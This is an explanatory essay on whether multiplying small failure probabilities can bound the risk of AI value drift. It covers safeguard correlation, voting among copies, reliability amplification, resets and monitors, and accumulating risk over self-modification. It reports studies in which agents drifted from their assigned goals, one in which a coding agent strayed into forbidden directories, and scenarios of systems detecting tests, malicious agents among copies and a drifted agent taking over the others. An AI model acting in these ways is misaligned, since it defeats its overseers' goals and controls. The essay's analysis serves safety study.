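# Multiplying small probabilities to bound the risk of AI value drift

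## How failure probabilities combine

Value drift is a change in the goals an AI system acts on, away from those it started with or those its developers intended. A system that runs for years has many chances to drift, but one argument that the danger is small relies on multiplying probabilities. The operator uses several safeguards, or runs many copies of the system that check one another, so that things go badly wrong only if many of them fail at once. If three failures each have a probability of one in a thousand, multiplying these probabilities gives one in a billion, and a few more safeguards bring the figure below any risk that people normally worry about.

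The multiplication is correct if the failures are independent. That condition is easy to state and often hard to establish.

### What counts as value drift

Suppose a pension fund puts an AI system in charge of its investments and instructs it to keep the portfolio's carbon emissions low. Over ten years, the developer retrains the system every few months, the fund runs forty copies of it, and each copy builds up its own record of emails, news and past trades. The copies' values have drifted if they come to pursue profit and give emissions little weight without anyone telling them to.

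Researchers have produced small versions of this. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in a simulated stock market as agents that acted through tools instead of just answering questions. In some runs the goal was to minimise emissions, and emails and news articles then encouraged the agent to pursue profit without ever ordering it to switch. All four models drifted to some degree, although the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in the hardest setting. A more everyday case from the same paper is a coding agent that has permission to edit certain files but gradually strays into forbidden directories. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation with newer models. These kept to their goal over 30 steps,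 but several drifted when given the record of a weaker model that had already drifted.

Retraining can also shift the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked these opinions during training. Fine-tuning one small model, Llama-3-3B, on real user conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. Fine-tuning it on a synthetic dataset instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These results are only indirect evidence about what an agent would do, because expressing an opinion in a chat reply involves less than acting on a goal.

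If a hardware fault, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit, changes one copy of the fund's system, that copy no longer matches the others, and standard error-correcting codes can find and repair the damage. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), point out that such codes guarantee correct storage and execution but don't prevent changes that come from processing data correctly. A system that works in the world has to learn new facts and adjust its rules of thumb. If its goals are intertwined with everything else it has learned, as human values seem to be, some of that learning may shift the goals without any hardware error.

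Nor is every change of behaviour a fault. The AI Alignment Forum's *Value Drift* entry (2024) applies the term to people too, whose values move with experience and outside influence, and few of us would want to reverse all of that. Suppose the fund's system sells its shares in a battery maker after learning that the factories burn coal. It has the same goal and a new fact. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest some signs that a system has gone further than this:

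- Its new aims plainly contradict a clear statement of the original ones.
- An earlier, less informed version, on hearing a faithful summary of the new aims or reasoning, would be confident that the system had broken a rule it never wanted broken.
- Its judgment depends on the order in which it met the arguments, or on something else that the system itself regards as irrelevant.

They concede that the right answer depends on the goal. Anyone who estimates the probability of drift therefore has to decide which changes to count, and a stricter definition gives a lower probability.

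### The chain rule and independence

Write A, B and C for the failures of three safeguards. The probability that all three fail, the joint failure probability, is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The second and third factors are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one event given that another has happened. This formula, called the chain rule, holds for any events and extends to any number of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set it out for engineers in its *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), a guide to working out how component failures combine to make a system fail. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) described the older handbook as the leading technical source on fault tree analysis.

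Failures are independent when learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the others. In this special case, P(B given A) equals P(B), P(C given A and B) equals P(C), and the chain rule reduces to the product P(A) × P(B) × P(C). In the *Fault Tree Handbook*'s examples, two components that run in parallel and in isolation from each other fail independently, but a resistor that overheats may change the probability that a nearby transistor fails.

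Dependence between failures can greatly raise the joint failure probability, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the pension fund relies on three safeguards: training that instils the right goals, a second AI model that monitors the first, and a yearly human audit. Each fails with probability 0.1, so if the failures are independent, the joint failure probability is 0.001. Now suppose the monitor learned from the same data as the system it watches, and therefore misses the problem half the time when the training has failed. The auditors rely on the monitor's reports, and miss the problem 60% of the time when both the training and the monitor have failed. The chain rule then gives a joint failure probability of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03, which is thirty times higher. Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal this difference, because each still has an overall failure rate of 0.1.

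Testing failures for independence two at a time is not enough to justify multiplying all their probabilities. Let A and B be independent failures with probability 1/2 each, and let C happen exactly when A and B both happen or both fail to happen. Any two of the three events are independent. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 1/8, but C happens whenever A and B both do, so the probability that all three happen is 1/4. The example is artificial, but it shows that an operator with ten safeguards could find all 45 pairs independent and still get the joint failure probability wrong.

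Dependence can also lower the joint probability. If you draw two cards from a pack without replacing the first, the chance of getting at least one ace is 0.149, and so is the chance of getting at least one king. The product of the two is 0.022, but the *Fault Tree Handbook* calculates the true chance of an ace and a king as 0.012, because an ace uses up one of only two places. A safeguard designed to catch what another one misses would have the same effect, since it would be most reliable when the other had failed. Nobody can tell from the individual failure rates whether the product is too high or too low, or by how much.

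### All must fail, or any one suffices

Multiplying failure probabilities makes sense only where harm requires every safeguard to fail. If n independent safeguards each fail with probability p, the probability that all of them fail is p^n, which shrinks with each added safeguard. Engineers call stacking safeguards like this defence in depth.

In other systems any single failure is enough to do the harm. A chain breaks when one link breaks. If n links fail independently with probability p each, the chance that all of them hold is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one failure is

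1 − (1 − p)^n,

which grows with n. With p at 0.01, ten links give a risk of about 0.10, a hundred give 0.63, and a thousand make failure practically certain. While the total stays small, simply adding up the probabilities comes close to the exact answer.

A sequence of updates fits this pattern if one bad update is enough to spoil the system's goals for good. The essay *Value drift threat models* describes a sequence of AI systems in which each builds or modifies the next, and only the motives that survive every handover remain at the end. For such sequences, we can define p, the per-step failure probability, as the chance that a step fails given that no earlier step has failed. If p is the same at every step, the formula above follows from the chain rule, even if the steps are not independent.

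Whether extra copies make a system safer depends on how many of them have to fail before harm follows. If the forty copies at the pension fund do harm only when all of them drift, each additional copy adds protection. If a single drifting copy can empty the accounts, each additional copy adds risk. With forty independent copies that each have a 0.01 probability of drifting, the probability that at least one drifts is about 0.33. A majority vote among the copies falls between these two cases.

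The two structures also occur together. Suppose three independent safeguards check each update, and each misses a bad update with probability 0.1. A bad update gets through all three with probability 0.001, but over a thousand bad updates, the chance that at least one gets through is 0.63.

In *STK3405*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Oslo, Huseby and Dahl consider components that are "associated", which means roughly that they tend to work together and fail together. They prove that anyone who wrongly assumes such components are independent will overestimate the reliability of a system that fails only if all of them fail, and underestimate the reliability of a system that fails if any one of them does. For systems that mix the two structures, they conclude that the error could go either way.

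The extreme case makes the reason plain. Take ten components that each fail with probability 0.1:

| | Independent failures | Perfectly correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Harm requires all ten to fail | 0.0000000001 | 0.1 |
| Any one failure causes harm | 0.65 | 0.1 |

With perfect correlation the ten components behave as one, and the distinction between the structures disappears.

### Ten safeguards

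The top row of that table is an example from Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which uses it to explain both the appeal of defence in depth for AI and its weak point. The paper compares a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If safety fails only when all ten fail together, and the failures are independent, the joint failure probability is 10^-10, a hundred million times lower than for the single technique. But if each technique is sure to fail whenever any of the others does, the joint failure probability stays at 0.1, and the single technique is safer.

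Real safeguards will mostly fall somewhere between these extremes. If the first safeguard fails with probability 0.1, and each of the nine later ones fails with probability 0.5 once all the earlier ones have failed, the chain rule gives a joint failure probability of 0.1 × 0.5^9, or about 0.0002. The nine extra safeguards then reduce the risk by a factor of about 500, but the result is still about two million times the figure that independence would give. If the conditional probabilities are 0.9 instead, the joint probability is about 0.04, and the extra safeguards reduce the risk by only a little more than half. A shared cause, such as a flaw in training data that all ten techniques rely on, could raise the conditional probabilities that far.

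### A bound that needs no independence

The probability that every safeguard fails is at most the failure probability of the most reliable one, however the failures depend on each other. In the chain rule, every factor after the first is a probability and so is at most 1, which means the product cannot exceed P(A). The safeguards can go into the formula in any order, so the product cannot exceed P(B) or P(C) either.

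For Dung and Mai's ten techniques, each with a failure rate of 0.1, the upper bound on the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1. Perfectly correlated failures reach this bound, so no lower one can be derived from the individual rates alone. The joint probability could also be zero, if the ten failures never all coincide. Even exact measurements of the individual rates would therefore leave the joint probability anywhere from 0 to 0.1.

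The bound is more useful when the safeguards differ in reliability. Suppose that three of them fail with probabilities 0.1, 0.05 and 0.001. An operator who can justify the 0.001 figure can claim a joint failure probability of at most 0.001 without knowing how the three failures are related, provided that adding the other two safeguards does not weaken the best one. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.000005, which is 200 times lower. To claim that figure, the operator needs evidence about how often the remaining safeguards fail when the others have already failed.

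The risk is also bounded when any one failure is enough. It is at least the failure probability of the least reliable component and at most the sum of all the individual probabilities. For the pension fund's forty copies, each with a 0.01 probability of failing, the risk is between 0.01 and 0.4.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to, using redundant systems among other methods. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that current safety techniques have many weaknesses in common. If so, the probability that they all fail together would be far higher than the product of their individual failure probabilities. Other critics object that small risks add up over a long series of updates, or that an estimate like 10^-10 is a poor guide to the real danger when the reasoning behind it has a much larger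 chance of being wrong.

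## The case that redundancy makes value drift negligible

Engineers build reliable computers out of parts that sometimes fail, by storing several copies of the data and repairing any that become corrupted. *AGI and Lock-in* applies the same idea to an AI system's goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an institution that hands all its essential work to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think such an institution could probably keep pursuing its original values for millions of years. Individual systems might occasionally drift, but the institution could organise its work so that its values would change only if many systems drifted in the same direction before anyone reset them.

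This claim is about what is feasible for an institution that wants its values to stay fixed, can spend heavily to keep them fixed, and already knows how to give an AI system the goals it intends. It leaves open what AI companies will actually do.

### Majority votes

The simplest kind of error correction keeps several copies and goes with the majority. Suppose three copies of the pension fund's AI system vote on each decision, and each copy independently votes the wrong way with probability 0.01. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three fail:

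3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298.

For an odd number of copies n, each failing with probability p, the general formula adds up the terms

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

for every k from (n + 1)/2 up to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. When p is small, nearly all of the total comes from the first term, in which the wrong side wins by a single vote.

| Copies | Failures needed to swing the vote | Probability that the majority is wrong |
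|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0003 (3 in 10,000) |
| 5 | 3 | 0.00001 (1 in 100,000) |
| 7 | 4 | 0.0000003 (3 in 10 million) |

Each extra pair of copies divides the probability that the majority goes wrong by about thirty. Seven copies cost seven times as much to run as one, but their majority goes wrong almost 30,000 times less often. Redundancy is attractive mainly because the cost grows in proportion to the number of copies, while the failure probability falls exponentially.

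### Keeping a file intact for a billion years

The institution first has to preserve a record of its goal. A written constitution leaves many cases open, and its writers can't explain what they meant after they die. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes storing whole AI minds instead. Such a mind could discuss edge cases with the founders at length, and the institution could start a fresh copy whenever it needed a ruling. Because the mind is a digital file, preserving it means preserving bits.

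A reader of the forum version of *AGI and Lock-in*, posted in October 2022, asked by what factor the storage for a petabyte of data would have to grow to keep the chance of any error in a billion years below 1%. Finnveden answered with a deliberately simple scheme. The computer stores each bit N times, uses the majority value in every calculation, and once a day resets all N bits to that value. He used an error rate for ordinary computer memory, which works out to a 1.5 × 10^-11 chance that a given bit flips on a given day.

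A single copy of a bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without a flip. With three copies, an error requires two of them to flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 3 × (1.5 × 10^-11)² per day. Over a billion years, the probability of an error is roughly 2 × 10^-10 for each bit. A petabyte contains 8 × 10^15 bits, so a million or two errors would still get through.

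With five copies, an error requires three to flip on the same day. The daily probability is then 10 × (1.5 × 10^-11)³, and the chance of even one error in the whole petabyte over a billion years is about 1 in 10,000, well below the 1% target.

The daily reset matters as much as the extra copies. Without it, flips would accumulate over the years until nearly every stored bit had flipped at least once, and a vote among five such bits would give almost no information about the original value. Because the reset clears errors each day, they can do harm only if several happen within the same day.

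Voting on bits doesn't protect against the loss of a whole hard drive, so Finnveden adds five backups in different parts of the world. He supposes that each has a 0.1% chance of being lost on any given day, and that the institution replaces a lost backup within a day. The probability that all five are lost on the same day is then 0.001^5, or 10^-15, and the chance that at least one is always available over the billion years is about 99.96%. Voting and backups together multiply the storage by 25.

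Another commenter worried that a civilisation using 96% of its storage for redundancy would lose out to less careful rivals. But only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would need this much protection. Better codes would also need less redundancy. According to the noisy-channel theorem, lengthening a sufficiently long message by a modest constant factor can make its error probability as small as the sender likes.

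Multiplying the probabilities is easier to justify for bit errors than for lost backups. *AGI and Lock-in* calls independence a fair assumption for small hardware errors, and there is no obvious reason why a cosmic ray hitting one memory chip would make a flip in another more likely. The document acknowledges that larger accidents are different, since a meteor that hits a computer destroys every bit in it, however the bits are encoded. The figure of 10^-15 a day means that all five backups would be lost at once about once in nearly three trillion years. If some worldwide disaster destroyed all five once in a million years on average, that would happen about a thousand times in a billion years.

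Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman address worldwide disasters with a separate argument. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten human civilisation mainly because their dust would block the sun for some years, and machines with nuclear power or enough stored energy could survive that period. The argument relies on the institution having uncontested military and economic dominance to protect it against deliberate attack.

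### Long computations

A stored mind also has to run, and a long computation has many steps at which an error can occur and spoil everything after it. The remedy is to break the computation into parts, run each part on several pieces of hardware, and pass on only the most common output. An error in one part then affects the next only if it produces the most common output.

In 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann studied how much hardware this redundancy requires. *AGI and Lock-in* draws on his result that the hardware only needs to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of operations.

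The reason follows from the exponential decline in the table. Suppose that a computation has w operations and that its designers will accept a total failure probability of d. Since small probabilities roughly add up, each operation may fail with a probability of at most about d/w. With r copies of the hardware, the failure probability of each operation shrinks roughly like e^(−cr), where c is a constant that depends on how reliable the hardware is. The designers therefore need

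e^(−cr) ≤ d/w, which means r ≥ (1/c) × ln(w/d).

Doubling the number of operations adds a fixed amount to r, no matter how long the computation is. The total work is proportional to w × log(w), compared with w for an unprotected computation.

In the voting example, the number of copies needed grows slowly with the length of the computation. If each copy fails with probability 0.01 at each step, five copies keep the risk at about 1% over a thousand steps. Nine copies keep it between 1% and 2% over a million steps, and thirteen do the same over a billion, so each thousandfold increase in length requires four more copies. The example assumes that the vote count never fails. Finnveden expects such errors to be negligible compared with those from cosmic rays, as long as the designers avoid introducing correlations that ruin the redundancy.

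If value drift behaved like these hardware errors, an institution would need only a few more copies of each AI system to put its systems through a million times as many updates without drift.

### From faulty hardware to drifting goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that individual AI systems do sometimes drift, and ask how an institution could remain stable anyway. It may be possible to build a system whose goal sits in a separate file that learning doesn't change. The institution could then store that file redundantly and would have little more to worry about. But they don't want to rely on this, since a system's goals may be mixed up with everything else it learns.

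Their first measure is to reset systems often to a state that the institution has thoroughly tested. Frequent resets give a system less time to stray. They also make testing easier, because testers need to consider only the shorter stretches of input that the system receives between resets.

Resets also make voting far more effective, for the same reason they do with bits. Suppose each of three copies has a 0.0001 chance of drifting on any day, and a copy that drifts stays that way until someone resets it. Without resets, each copy has a 0.31 chance of drifting within ten years, and the chance that at least two drift is 0.22, so the vote barely helps. If the institution resets all three every night, the majority goes wrong only when at least two copies drift on the same day, which has a probability of 3 × 10^-8 per day, or about 0.0001 over the ten years.

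Some work does not allow nightly resets. A copy that manages the pension fund's investments has to remember why it bought them, and a researcher may need months of accumulated thought. For these jobs, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests supervision by copies that have changed less. The supervisors follow the work in less depth, so they are less exposed to whatever might cause drift. They may not be able to judge every action, but they can block the catastrophic ones. In research and engineering, for example, the institution would first look for the smallest change that gives a trusted system a necessary skill. Copies that spend much less time on the subject would then have to approve every insight or design the researcher produced.

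Supervisors could each have their own understanding of the institution's goal and compare the other systems' aims with it. For complicated goals, the document leans towards having a central group of systems interpret the goal, while supervisors check that all the other systems know roughly what that group would say and intend to follow it. A system that meets an unfamiliar case would then ask for guidance. This makes the central group a single point of failure. To counter this, the institution could have several groups interpret the goal and settle their differences before anyone else acts on the result.

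For high-stakes decisions, the institution would start many copies of the original system and give each one the evidence and arguments in a different order. If the copies reached different verdicts, something irrelevant would be influencing their judgment. The institution could also run several similar systems on the same task and take a majority vote, but the document claims only that voting would eliminate drift that is "effectively random". If the same information moves every copy in the same direction, they will all vote for the same wrong answer.

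The document relies on tests and on avoiding risky inputs to guard against this systematic kind of drift. Testers could put copies of a system through simulated crises and check its internal computations for signs that it was trying to tell whether it was being tested. If the testers were at least as capable as the system, they could find and remove clues that would reveal a test.

However, testers cannot produce some inputs. A system could behave well until it saw the prime factors of some enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. The institution might supervise a system whenever it meets an input of a kind that nobody could have tested. If an argument kept corrupting systems or causing disagreements that nobody could resolve, the institution could build weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from other systems. At the extreme, it could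 stop all philosophical inquiry, or stop technological progress as well.

These last measures remove the occasions for drift, so they would work without multiplying small probabilities. But they have serious drawbacks, and most institutions would presumably not want to adopt them. An institution that wants to keep learning has to rely more on the other safeguards, and on the assumption that they fail independently of one another.

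### Reliability amplification

Voting is straightforward when there is one correct answer, as there is for a stored bit. It is harder for AI agents, which choose among many possible actions, several of which may be good. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a form of redundancy for this harder case.

He came to it through a plan to build a strong AI agent by combining many weaker ones. Combining them carelessly makes the result less reliable, because a single malicious agent can ruin a decision. Repeating the process to get ever stronger agents would push the probability of failure towards 1. The plan therefore needed a second step that restored reliability after each gain in capability.

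In Christiano's scheme, three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They then hold an approval vote, in which each agent can approve as many proposals as it likes, and the scheme picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. Suppose each agent is malicious with a small probability ε. The scheme fails if two or more are malicious, but the probability of this is about 3ε², which is small enough to ignore. The probability that exactly one is malicious is about 3ε. If the two good agents could not tell good proposals from bad ones, the scheme would in effect pick at random, and the bad proposal would win a third of the time. The failure probability would then be about 3ε × 1/3 = ε, the same as for a single agent.

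The benefit of redundancy therefore depends on whether the good agents can recognise a bad proposal. Suppose ε is 0.01 and a lone malicious agent gets its way 5% of the time. The failure probability is then about 0.0018, which is less than a fifth of a single agent's but six times the 0.0003 that a majority vote achieves when the right answer is clear. In the best case, the failure probability falls from ε to something proportional to ε². Christiano expected that real agents, who recognise bad proposals imperfectly, would more likely reduce it only by a constant factor.

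He described several ways this is harder than protecting a computation. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks among the hundred at random. If the agents with good answers can't recognise that the others' answers are also good, no number of agents will bring the risk below 1%. The agents must also be roughly equal in ability, since a malicious superintelligence would probably win over two well-meaning humans. Arguing about one another's proposals also leaves the agents less time to think about their own.

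Redundancy is also harder to maintain when plans are long, because three honest agents may propose three different first steps, each of which makes sense only as part of its own plan. Once the group chooses a step, it depends on the agent that proposed it to carry out the rest of the plan, and the other two no longer provide protection. Christiano answered that the agents would have to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. He thought it quite plausible, though far from certain, that the gain from reliability amplification could outweigh the loss in capability.

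A commenter objected that the scheme requires each agent to have a small probability of failure on every input. Voting does harm on questions that most agents get wrong. If each copy independently fails with probability 0.6, a majority of three fails with probability 0.65 and a majority of five with probability 0.68. Christiano's definitions exclude this case because he counts an agent as benign only if it behaves well on all inputs. He treated agents that fail on a small fraction of inputs as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. An operator therefore cannot justify voting by pointing to a low average failure rate, because copies that fail on 1% of questions may all fail on the same 1%, and inputs that are hard for one copy are often hard for the rest.

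### Drift without any malfunction

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that error correction does not help against drift that comes from learning. They consider one form of this drift especially difficult. An AI system has to express its goal in terms of other concepts, such as "democracy" or "harm", and if its understanding of those concepts changes as it learns, the goal may change too.

A commenter on the forum version imagined a civilisation committed to producing as much pleasure as possible, with a design for matter that does this. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a new design that would supposedly produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a flaw in reasoning that the civilisation's other AI systems share. They check the argument and approve it, quite possibly by a unanimous vote, and from then on the civilisation fills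 space with something nobody wanted, even though all its backups are intact.

One respondent suggested that the civilisation could redo its thinking under many different conditions and have many people and AI systems review each argument. This would help if at least some of the reviewers lacked the flaw. The respondent acknowledged that, for civilisations that want to keep thinking about their values, the reliability of their reasoning is an open question. A more cautious civilisation could confine nearly all its AI systems to narrow jobs and forbid anything resembling philosophy, though the person who suggested this called it a bad idea.

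Shulman has argued that self-replicating space probes could carry their instructions across the galaxy with far fewer mutations than living things accumulate. When a critic took him to be relying on error-correcting codes to keep a probe's goals stable, he replied that this overstated their role. He said the codes keep the original programs available for eons to evaluate later changes, but don't cover every change that could come from learning. He added that there were other reasons a system that learns might keep its properties, whether good or terrible.

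*AGI and Lock-in* also places different levels of confidence in different parts of its argument. It treats the preservation of information as solid, but is less certain that AI systems can be kept motivated to follow the stored values. It reports no convincing objection to complete stability, but also no argument that identifies and rules out every source of drift. It is most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could simply stop changing. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, the paper judges that a society that remains stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible.

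"More likely than not" is a much weaker claim than the 1 in 10,000 chance that Finnveden calculated for errors in the stored file. That figure applies to hardware faults, which are plausibly independent and occur at a rate engineers can measure. Nobody has comparable figures for the chance that learning changes a system's goals, or for the chance that it changes the goals of several copies at once. The authors give good reasons to think that an institution could reduce both chances, but they do not calculate by how much.

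### Splitting one agent into many

An online argument in October 2024 raised the question of whether separate agents would really fail separately. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser with the protest group Stop AI, had argued that AGI would keep producing failures that no control system could fully correct, and that over a long enough period this pushed the risk of human extinction above 99%. A commenter answered that a powerful agent would try to reduce its own failure rate and avoid depending on any single point of failure.

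The commenter then supposed that an agent has at least some small probability, epsilon, of going wrong in any given year, and asked why it couldn't split into several roughly uncorrelated agents. Each would control part of the resources, so the others could fight and contain any one that went wrong. The risk should then fall to some fraction of epsilon. The commenter compared this to a democracy, in which one person going mad does much less damage than a mad dictator would.

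Ellen replied that the failures might become correlated. If one part of the machinery fails by hijacking another, the first failure causes the second. Ellen also doubted that software running across a connected network would have stable boundaries between agents, or that the other agents could always contain one that had gained an advantage. Ellen thought the comparison with democracy failed too, because the citizens of a democracy are all humans with similar needs. The two did not reach agreement, and the commenter eventually gave up on the discussion.

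A rough calculation shows that both of them had a point. Suppose ten agents each have a 0.01 probability of going wrong in a year, and the others can contain the damage unless six or more go wrong together. If the failures are independent, the probability of that is about 2 × 10^-10. Now suppose that an agent that has gone wrong has a 1% chance of taking over the rest. The chance that at least one of the ten goes wrong is about 0.1, so the yearly risk of a takeover is about 0.001. That is still a tenth of the risk from a single agent, which supports the commenter's claim of "some fraction", but it is about five million times the figure for independent failures.

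If a failed agent's chance of taking over the others is 10% instead of 1%, the yearly risk returns to about 1%, so splitting the agent has no benefit. In general, splitting one agent into n reduces the risk only if that chance is below about 1/n. Beyond a certain point, adding agents increases the risk, because a takeover could start with any of them. An institution that relied on this redundancy would need to know how well its agents could resist one another, which it could not learn from how often each failed alone.

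## The case that small failures add up over time

An institution that resets its AI systems every night takes the same small risk of value drift more than 365,000 times in a thousand years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this problem for AI systems that rewrite their own code in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). Suppose such a system rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite has a 10^-9 chance of corrupting its goals, however well the earlier ones went. The chance that at least one rewrite corrupts them is

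1 − (1 − 10^-9)^(10^9) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63.

If each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure over ten billion rewrites is 0.99995. To keep that risk at 1% over a billion rewrites, the designers would have to reduce the chance per rewrite to about 10^-11.

How much this matters depends on the number of steps. If the pension fund's developer retrains its system forty times in ten years, a risk of 10^-9 each time adds up to very little. Yudkowsky had in mind a system that improves itself repeatedly at computer speed. He argued that the designers of such a system must make sure that new steps add no significant new risk, because a low chance of failure at each step is not enough.

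### Proof as a way out

Yudkowsky thought mathematical proof might keep small risks from adding up. Before each rewrite, the system would have to prove that the new version keeps the old goals. If the axioms behind the proofs are true, a long series of proven steps is as safe as a single one. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are wrong, the risk from wrong axioms is at most 1%, whether the system rewrites itself once or a billion times, because every step relies on the same axioms. When a single failure is enough to do the harm, correlation between steps makes the total risk lower than it would be if each step had the same chance of failing independently.

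He limited the proposal to certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of development, and pointed out that they would take place inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. He also said the paper was very far from describing how a realistic AI would work. He defended it by arguing that someone who can't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power doesn't understand the game well enough to build a chess computer with limited power.

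In the discussion, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, doubted that proofs of safety were feasible or necessary. He noted that nearly any form of learning changes the system that learns, so ordinary algorithms already modified themselves all the time.

The proof approach also ran into a problem in logic. An agent that approves a successor has to trust the successor's proofs, but Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the relevant kind can't prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. In the simplest design, the agent can therefore only vouch for a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own, so the proof system weakens with each handover. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that agents who reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle. Armstrong did not show that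 such agents would preserve their properties. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind for idealised agents that maximise expected utility, which are far from a guarantee about a trained neural network.

### Repair, and flaws that may not exist

When Yudkowsky made the same argument in another online discussion, a reader objected that a bug need not survive a billion modifications, because the fourth or tenth generation of the system may find and fix what the original designers missed. Others replied that the bug might be in the code that decides which modifications to make, and might also cause the system to misjudge other bugs. They also doubted that fixing the bug would restore the original goal. If retraining makes the pension fund's system worse at picking shares, the fund loses money and somebody investigates, but returns may improve if retraining makes the system care less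 about emissions.

Even imperfect repair would slow the accumulation of risk. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent's run with three states: clean, contaminated by an error, and irreversibly failed. An agent can recover from contamination, and its long-run survival depends mainly on how often it does. Suppose contamination occurs once in a thousand steps and the agent recovers 99 times out of 100. Irreversible failure then occurs about once in 100,000 steps, a hundred times less often than without recovery, but it is still almost certain within a million steps.

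Another reader disputed the assumption that each rewrite brings a fresh risk, arguing that the design either contains a flaw that sometimes corrupts the goals or it doesn't. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a flaw that corrupts the goals in one rewrite in ten, and that without the flaw every rewrite is safe. The chance of corruption over a billion rewrites is then 50%, and ten safe rewrites in a row lower the chance that the flaw exists to 26%. The reader admitted that this only works for flaws that cause corruption often. Ten safe rewrites are almost no evidence against a flaw that corrupts the goals once in a billion rewrites, and such a flaw could still corrupt a system that rewrites itself a billion times.

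### Risks that shrink fast enough

Jonah Sinick, another participant in the 2013 discussion, pointed out that the total risk can stay small even if the per-step risk never reaches zero, as long as it keeps falling. If the chance of failure is 0.01 at the first step, 0.001 at the second, 0.0001 at the third and so on, the probabilities add up to about 1.1%, even over infinitely many steps.

The general condition is simple. Let p1, p2, p3 and so on be the failure probabilities of independent steps, each below 1. The chance of never failing is

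(1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × (1 − p3) × …

and it is positive exactly when p1 + p2 + p3 + … has a finite sum. To see why, note that 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), so the chance of surviving many steps is at most e raised to minus the sum of their probabilities. If the sum grows without limit, this goes to zero. If the sum is finite, then from some step onwards the remaining probabilities add up to less than 1/2, which leaves at least a 1/2 chance of surviving all those later steps. The system also has a positive chance of surviving the finite number of steps before that.

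The condition also covers dependent steps, provided that each probability is the chance of failure given no failure before it.

| Failure probability at successive steps | Sum | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 every time | infinite | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, … | infinite | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25, … | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001, … | 0.011 | 0.989 |

The second row shows that a risk can fall towards zero but still fall too slowly. The first and third rows show that a system with a 25% risk at its first step can have better prospects in the very long run than one whose risk stays at one in a billion per step.

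One commenter asked Sinick why the probabilities would fall. The commenter found it implausible that people or weaker AI systems would solve a series of problems on the system's behalf, and thought it absurd that anyone could know enough about this to assign such probabilities. Sinick compared the system to the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time and then began to grow reliably, and said he would expect an AI's goals to become more stable in a similar way. The comparison is weak evidence because economic growth makes people richer and gives them reasons to keep it going, while a system whose goals have shifted slightly has no obvious reason to shift them back.

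### Steinhardt's martingale

Steinhardt offered a different way to survive indefinitely despite some risk along the way, based on the theory of martingales. A martingale is a random process like a fair game, in which a gambler's money after the next round will, on average, equal what the gambler has now.

Benja Fallenstein, another participant, illustrated the idea with a civilisation that controls some share of the universe's resources. If the share ever falls to zero, it stays there. Suppose the civilisation finds a strategy under which its expected share next year is always at least as large as its share today. If it starts with 99%, its expected share at any later date is at least 99%. Since no share can exceed 100%, the chance that it has lost everything by then is at most 1%.

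For an AI system, some measure of its quality would replace the share of resources, with zero meaning catastrophe. The system can take a risk only if success would raise its quality enough to keep the average from falling. For example, a system at 0.99 that takes a step with a 0.5% chance of ruin has to rise to at least 0.995 if the step succeeds. After that, the total risk it can ever take is about 0.5%. In effect, the system has a lifetime limit on risk, and each gamble uses up part of it.

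Fallenstein objected that this mostly restated the problem, because everyone already wanted a positive chance of never failing, and the martingale condition describes such a system without explaining how to build it. Steinhardt replied that a restatement can suggest new approaches. For example, a designer might let the system take a risk only if it expected to learn enough about the world, or about what people want, to reduce its future risks by as much. Yudkowsky still couldn't see where the statistical guarantees would come from. He argued that guarantees from testing depend on future situations resembling the test cases, so they fail whenever the context changes. Steinhardt answered that not all statistical tests need the cases to be independent and drawn from the same distribution.

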